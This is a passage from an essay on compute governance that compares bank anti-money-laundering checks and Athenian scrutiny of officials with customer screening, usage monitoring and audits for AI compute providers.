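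Another difficulty is that officials don't agree on what the rules are for, as Ferwerda points out in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering* (2018). Those he spoke to in the EU named aims including confiscating assets, fighting drug crime and tax evasion, and complying with the FATF's recommendations. If the aim is to comply with the recommendations, a country can succeed without catching any launderers. The FATF has found that strong compliance doesn't necessarily reduce illegal activity, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026).

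The checks also produce information for investigators. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 per cent of such reports. The Regulatory Review lists the large number of unused reports among common criticisms of the American system.

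But a report can be useful even if no one contacts the bank, because investigators can search the database years later. IRS criminal investigators say that in more than 80 per cent of the cases they recommended for prosecution in recent years, the main suspect appeared in reports filed under the bank secrecy law. This is the strongest figure in the system's favour, though it doesn't show how many of those cases would have failed without the reports. Banks must also report ordinary cash transactions above $10,000, so many innocent business owners would appear in the database too.

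Pol accepts that the reports lead to arrests and seizures. In Scoop's *Anti-money laundering rules "almost completely ineffective"*, a New Zealand news report, he calls their effect on the individual criminals they identify "profound" but says that crime as a whole hardly changes. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, conclude more cautiously that the system is expensive and "seems far from effective", although its results are hard to measure. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion, because there are many examples of financial checks that helped to catch someone but no good estimate of how much crime they prevent.

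### Customers who lose their accounts

A bank that fears a fine can refuse a customer instead of investigating him. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021/22, up from about 45,000 in 2016/17, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. These figures don't show how many of the customers were innocent. IEA's *Debanked* (2024), a paper from a free-market think tank in London, puts the number of innocent people punished at many tens of thousands a year. The think tank was campaigning against the rules, and accounts can be closed for other reasons, but the banks' behaviour in the field experiment makes the general complaint plausible. If banks respond to risk by refusing customers instead of checking them more closely, honest customers from risky places will lose out.

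The British government responded by requiring banks to explain account closures and give 90 days' notice, up from 60. Belgium and France go further and give people a legal right to an account. The Center for Global Development's *Balancing Financial Integrity with Financial Inclusion* (2016) recommends that regulators weigh the danger of excluding people when deciding how strict identity checks should be.

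Refusing a compute customer usually does less harm than refusing someone a bank account, because people often need an account to receive their wages and few need 760 advanced chips. But suppliers, like banks, have an incentive to refuse whole groups, as the reported halt in server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries suggests. A notice period would be a poor remedy, because a customer might finish a large training run in 90 days. It would be better to tell customers quickly why they were refused and let them correct mistakes about their ownership.

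### From banks to compute providers

Compute rules, like banking rules, rely on private firms to check customers who may be abroad and may be owned through several layers of companies. The findings about nominees and representatives therefore apply directly to compute providers. A provider learns very little about who will use the chips by checking the passport of whoever signs the contract.

The bank experiment also found that banks were no more lenient with richer customers. This complicates the argument that sellers fail to check because they want the sale, and suggests that routine can matter as much as greed. Larger fines may not help much if employees go on filling in the same form. But the effect of naming the IRS suggests that firms respond to an enforcer they have reason to fear. The Bureau of Industry and Security can threaten a foreign data centre's supply of chips, so in this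 respect it is probably more like the IRS than the FATF.

The poor American results point to gaps in domestic regulation. The United States promoted ownership rules abroad while leaving its own company agents largely unregulated, and the November 2026 rule appears not to cover data centres in the United States.

Banks and compute providers differ most in how many customers they have. Large banks have millions of accounts and can't investigate each one in depth, and most of the alerts they look into are false. A compute provider may have only a few dozen customers above the federal threshold. It can visit their offices, read their audited accounts and ask their other suppliers about them.

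Having few customers doesn't guarantee good checks. Findley and colleagues mostly measured whether firms asked for documents at all, so their experiments provide little evidence of how well a careful firm can detect an elaborate lie like the one alleged in the Super Micro case.

Compute providers can also keep measuring a customer's usage after the first check, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes. But they would probably have to pool their records to catch a customer that split its work among several providers. Banks have the same problem, because each sees only its own part of a customer's activity.

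No researcher appears to have published a test of compute providers like those of banks and company agents. A regulator could run one by forming companies with different owners and asking providers for quotes on 800 chips. The small number of providers would limit what the regulator could learn. If 40 providers each received three requests and 12 of the 120 led to an offer without proper checks, the true failure rate could plausibly lie between 5 and 17 per cent. That range would be too wide to show whether providers treated risky customers differently, but the regulator would know which providers had failed and could inspect them.

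## What a check at entry can achieve, and what later audits add

Even a compute provider that examined every customer carefully would let some dangerous ones through and turn some harmless ones away. How often these errors happen depends on how accurate the check is and what share of applicants are dangerous.

Suppose 1,000 companies apply to rent large amounts of compute, and ten of them intend serious harm. The check catches 80 per cent of the dangerous companies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. (These figures are invented, because nobody has measured either rate for compute customers.) The provider flags about 57 companies, of which eight, or 14 per cent, are dangerous:

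(10 × 0.80) ÷ (10 × 0.80 + 990 × 0.05) = 8 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 0.14

Two dangerous companies pass. The check is still useful, because only about 1 in 470 approved companies is dangerous, compared with 1 in 100 applicants. But it flags about six harmless companies for every dangerous one. Refusing every flagged company makes sense only if admitting a dangerous company does more than six times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. That may well be true of frontier training, though a provider could also investigate flagged companies further.

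Investigation is much easier when there are few applicants. If each file takes an examiner two weeks, two people can review 50 files in a year, but 1,000 files would take about 40 people. The table assumes that one of 50 large buyers is dangerous.

| | 1,000 applicants, quick check | 50 large buyers, quick check | 50 large buyers, close examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous applicants | 10 | 1 | 1 |
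| Share of dangerous applicants caught | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Share of harmless applicants flagged | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Harmless applicants flagged | About 49 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Share of flagged applicants who are dangerous | 14% | 25% | 66% |
| Chance that at least one dangerous applicant passes | 89% | 20% | 5% |

The rise from 14 to 25 per cent comes entirely from assuming that 2 per cent of large buyers are dangerous, compared with 1 per cent of the bigger group. The further rise to 66 per cent comes from the closer examination.

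The table uses a fixed catch rate, which favours the check because applicants can learn what examiners look for. They can also try again. A dangerous company with a 20 per cent chance of passing would have a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts under different names, if each attempt were independent. Providers could reduce this risk by telling one another about refusals. The risk was smaller in Athens because a rejected candidate could not change his parentage.

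### People who never apply

Some dangerous companies would not apply if they expected to be caught. Suppose 30 dangerous companies would apply if there were no check, and the check deters 20 of them. If the provider then catches eight of the remaining ten, the check has kept out 28, but the provider's records contain only eight refusals. A check that deterred all 30 would produce no correct refusals and might look like a waste of money.

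The dangerous companies that deterrence fails to keep away will tend to be those with the best cover stories, so the check may catch a smaller share of dangerous applicants even as it does more good by deterring others. Harmless companies may also stay away, perhaps because they can't afford the lawyers or don't want to reveal their investors, and they won't appear in any record of refusals either.

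Since a rejected Athenian candidate lost only the post, the main deterrent was probably public exposure. Blackwell (2003), in *Athenian Democracy*, suggests that the right to complain before the Assembly discouraged some bad behaviour. He cites Aeschines's story of Pittalacus, whose attackers tried to placate him the next day because the Assembly was about to meet and they feared the whole city would hear what they had done. The story concerns an assault, not a scrutiny, but a candidate for office had the same reason to fear public accusations.

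If a cloud company turns a customer down confidentially, the customer avoids public embarrassment and loses little more than the time it spent applying. A confidential system therefore needs penalties for false answers if it is to deter applicants who have no reputation to protect.

### Selection by lot

Voters can reject a bad candidate before any examiner sees him, but when Athens chose a man by lot, the scrutiny was its first chance to judge whether he should have the post. Todd notes that every known contested case except that of Theramenes concerned an office filled by lot. This fits the idea that the scrutiny mattered more for those offices, but it is weak evidence because Athens filled most of its offices by lot.

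The lot also made the examiners' task easier. If 1 per cent of the volunteers were hostile to the democracy, a Council of 500 would include five of them on average, and a check that caught 80 per cent would leave one. Even five could not have done much against 495 colleagues, and a hostile faction could not win extra seats by campaigning. *Lanni and Vermeule* (2012), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, quotes the legal scholars Adriaan Lanni and Adrian Vermeule as saying that a major purpose of the lot was to stop any one magistrate from gaining too much power.

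Compute goes to whoever asks for it and can pay, so a dangerous group with enough money can place a very large order. A hostile Athenian could not use the lot to get a more powerful office than the one he had entered for. A mistake at entry can therefore do much more harm in the compute market. Investors and lenders have often examined a large compute customer already, whereas nobody had examined an Athenian councillor before his scrutiny, but their main concern is whether they will get their money back.

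### Open courts and confidential decisions

Most Athenian courts had 500 jurors, according to Aristotle, and officials combined two or three courts for the most important public cases. They assigned jurors to courts by lot on the day, so that nobody could pack a court with friends. Each juror received two bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem and one with a solid stem. He covered the stems with his fingers as he voted, so the parties could not see how he voted.

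These precautions made bribery difficult, and the number of jurors could also reduce honest mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet explained why in 1785. If each of 501 jurors has a 55 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 99 per cent of the time. But mistakes are often not independent. If a shared prejudice reduces each juror's chance of being right to 45 per cent, the majority will be right only about 1 per cent of the time. A large panel therefore protects well against a few corrupt members but very little against popular hatred, the danger that candidates with a civil-war record faced.

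A seller is biased towards approval because it wants the sale, while an agency may refuse too readily because it will be blamed for a disaster and nobody will notice a good company it turned away. An agency may also follow its government's trade policy. But its staff can understand ownership charts and intelligence reports that would mean little to 500 people chosen at random. Athenian jurors needed less expertise, since most of the official questions concerned family, taxes and military service.

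Scrutiny in Athens was also partly reciprocal. *Dangerous Counsel*, a book on accountability in ancient Greece, points out that so many citizens held office that the same people judged others and answered for their own conduct at different times. A councillor who voted to reject someone on a flimsy accusation might have faced a similar one himself the next time he was chosen by lot for a post. Customers never get to examine their compute provider in this way.

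Holding compute hearings in public would reveal a developer's plans to its competitors and might expose the government's sources. These are good reasons to keep the evidence confidential, but they don't justify hiding the criteria or the number of refusals. An agency could publish both, along with its reasons for refusing, without identifying the companies. Outsiders could then see whether the agency was refusing, for example, every applicant from one country.

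Appeals matter more when the original decision is secret, because nobody else can spot a mistake. If the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses an export licence, the supplier can appeal within the Commerce Department, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. If a supplier turns a customer away without applying for a licence, there is no government decision for the customer to appeal.

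An appeal also gives dangerous applicants another chance. Suppose an independent panel, as accurate as the provider, hears an appeal from each of the 57 flagged companies. The number of harmless companies refused falls from about 49 to two or three, but the expected number of dangerous companies that pass rises from 2 to 3.6. If every company instead had to satisfy both the provider and the panel, only 0.4 dangerous companies would pass on average, but about 97 harmless ones would fail. In practice the panel would see much of the same evidence and repeat some of the same mistakes, so adding it would change the results less under either arrangement. An appeal is most useful when the applicant can bring new evidence, such as proof that a blacklisted investor has sold its shares.

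### Checks during and after an official's year

An Athenian who wrongly passed the scrutiny would soon face other checks. The civic year was divided into ten prytanies of 35 or 36 days, and Aristotle reports that in each one the Assembly voted on whether the officials were doing their jobs properly. A general who lost this vote stood trial, and he resumed his command if the court acquitted him.

Ten councillors, chosen by lot, also audited officials' accounts in every prytany. The officials who received public revenue shared it out in the council chamber, then returned the next day to read out what they had done and ask whether anyone knew of any wrongdoing. A private citizen could report an official to the Council at any time for breaking the law.

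Repeated checks can be effective even if each one is poor. If each of ten checks had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a corrupt official, and the chances were independent, 89 per cent of corrupt officials would be exposed by the end of the year:

1 − (1 − 0.20)^10 ≈ 0.89

An official who hid his thefts well in the first prytany would probably hide them in the second too, so the true figure would be lower. But the later checks had an advantage over the scrutiny, because the examiners could look at what the man had done in office.

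Terms were short, and Aristotle reports that a man could serve on the Council twice but hold any other civilian office only once. Military officers could serve any number of times, presumably so that the city could keep its good generals. Most officials also worked on boards, so a dishonest treasurer had to deceive or recruit his colleagues.

The final check was the euthynai, the audit of an official's accounts and conduct after his term. Ten accountants and their ten assistants examined the accounts and brought each official before a court. An official convicted of embezzlement or taking bribes had to pay ten times the amount. Stealing would therefore lose him money on average if he had more than a 10 per cent chance of being caught. For a lesser offence, which Kenyon translates as "unfair dealing", he paid only the sum that the court assessed, which doubled if he paid late.

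A second group of officials, the examiners, then heard complaints about matters that the accounts might not show. Each tribe had one examiner, with two assistants, and he sat in the marketplace by the statue of the tribe's legendary hero. For three days after an official had passed his audit in court, anyone could hand the examiner a tablet with the official's name, the alleged offence and a proposed penalty. If the examiner thought the complaint justified, he passed it to other magistrates, who could bring the case to court.

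Even an official who had handled no money had to submit accounts. According to Aeschines, in the translation on Perseus, the law required him to write, "I have neither received nor spent any public funds." This was useful because an accuser could prove a signed statement false, whereas an official who said nothing might have just forgotten.

According to Aeschines, an official who had not yet submitted his accounts could not leave the country, dedicate his property to a god, leave it to anyone in a will or be adopted into another family. The city in effect held his property as security until the audit was over. Aeschines cited these rules in his case against Ctesiphon, so he had a strong reason to make them sound strict.

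This system had a drawback, since a talented treasurer had to leave just as he was learning the job. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism in Ancient Athens*, Lanni and Vermeule (2013) argue that the Athenians designed their institutions to prevent the worst outcomes and accepted missing some of the best. They consider selection by lot, rotation and shared boards lasting successes, but think ostracism, a vote to exile a politician for ten years, increased the danger of domination it was meant to reduce.

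### Monitoring compute during use

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues also propose that compute providers keep checking customers after they sign a contract. If providers kept billing records longer, investigators could trace a harmful model to whoever trained it.

The proposal for verification goes further. The provider would compare what a customer said with the customer's actual use of the chips. For example, a developer might say it was training several small models when the pattern of use suggested one very large one. The provider could then ask for an explanation or tell the regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that spot checks may be enough for less risky work, while riskier work may need continuous monitoring.

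A provider could also enforce the rules by slowing a customer's work, stopping a particular job or closing the account. Heim and colleagues add that a provider could withhold chips until a developer proved that it had notified the government of a large training run. This would check each run at entry, which works better than a single check on the company when a customer's plans change.

These methods resemble the work of the Athenian accountants more than that of the examiners. A provider can measure how much compute a customer uses, but it currently can't tell what data the customer is training on, or whether the customer has run a required safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. A model intended for breaking into computers might look much like an ordinary coding assistant from the outside. To learn a model's purpose, a regulator would probably need people inside the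 company to speak up. California's law on frontier models protects employees who report serious dangers, so it is one of the closer equivalents to the examiner's seat in the marketplace.

The accountants also did not depend on the officials they audited for their income, whereas a provider depends on its customers. A government inspector could partly address this conflict of interest by repeating a random sample of the provider's checks. Large technology companies that train models in their own data centres would need an outside inspector to do all the checks.

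Lanni and Vermeule warn that precautions can make a danger worse, cost too much or fail because nobody has a reason to apply them. Compute monitoring could go wrong in each of these ways. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, where nobody would be watching, which is why Heim and colleagues think governments need to act together. Without a high threshold, monitoring would be expensive and intrusive. A provider might also ignore suspicious activity unless it faced a penalty.

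Developers' reports are closer to the accounts that Athenian officials wrote themselves, and California does not require an outside auditor to check these reports. The state's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, whereas an Athenian who hid a theft risked having to pay ten times what he had taken. Legislators could also borrow the rule about empty accounts and make developers regularly sign a statement that they have had no incidents to report, so that a developer that had covered one up would have to lie in writing.

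### Models that cannot be recalled

Athenians could often undo what a bad official had done by removing him, recovering the money and overturning unlawful decrees. A trained model is a file, and nobody can reliably recall it once others have copies. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 810 gigabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits per second could copy in about 11 minutes. Even a thorough audit after training could easily come too late to prevent the model from spreading.

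The contrast is not absolute. A general could lose a fleet, and no later trial would bring back the crews. A provider also keeps some control over a model while the only copy is in its data centre, because the provider can cut off access. Even a stolen model needs chips, and running a large one at scale takes a great many.

This remaining control is weaker for models that anyone can download. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of controlling models in use and finds that 15 rely on technology that large companies already sell or operate. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Someone who retrains a model can remove its built-in safeguards, although a platform that hosts the model can still apply its own. Ansari concludes that training-compute thresholds are a useful first screen but do not govern what happens to a model afterwards.

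A stricter entry check would let fewer dangerous companies through but refuse more harmless ones. Suppose the provider in the first example tightens its standard, so that it catches 95 per cent of dangerous companies but wrongly refuses 20 per cent of harmless ones. The number of dangerous companies that pass falls from two to 0.5 on average, while the number of harmless companies refused rises from about 49 to 198.

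The provider could instead keep the original check and monitor everyone who passed. If monitoring stopped three-quarters of the remaining dangerous companies before they finished training, an average of half a dangerous company would again get through. Even if the provider also wrongly interrupted 5 per cent of the harmless companies it monitored, the two checks together would affect about 97 harmless companies, and roughly half of those would only be interrupted. These figures are invented, and monitoring would look worse if it caught fewer dangerous companies. But a stricter entry check can't help when an honest company changes hands, loses its model to hackers or decides halfway through to do something else.

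Irreversibility is therefore a stronger argument for control throughout training than for a very strict check at the start. It also suggests adding a check just before a developer releases a model or moves it out of a secure data centre. The Athenians did something similar with the Council's most irreversible power, execution. After Eumelides rescued Lysimachus from the executioner, they required a court to decide before the Council could execute anyone, rather than making it harder to become a councillor.

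When a company buys chips and takes them away, oversight depends mostly on the check before the sale. A strict entry check therefore makes more sense for that buyer than for a customer who rents the same chips by the hour.

Control during training also depends on regulators knowing where the large clusters are. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that spreading training across many small sites weakens this control, and recommends making owners register any cluster that exceeds a threshold for either computing power or memory.
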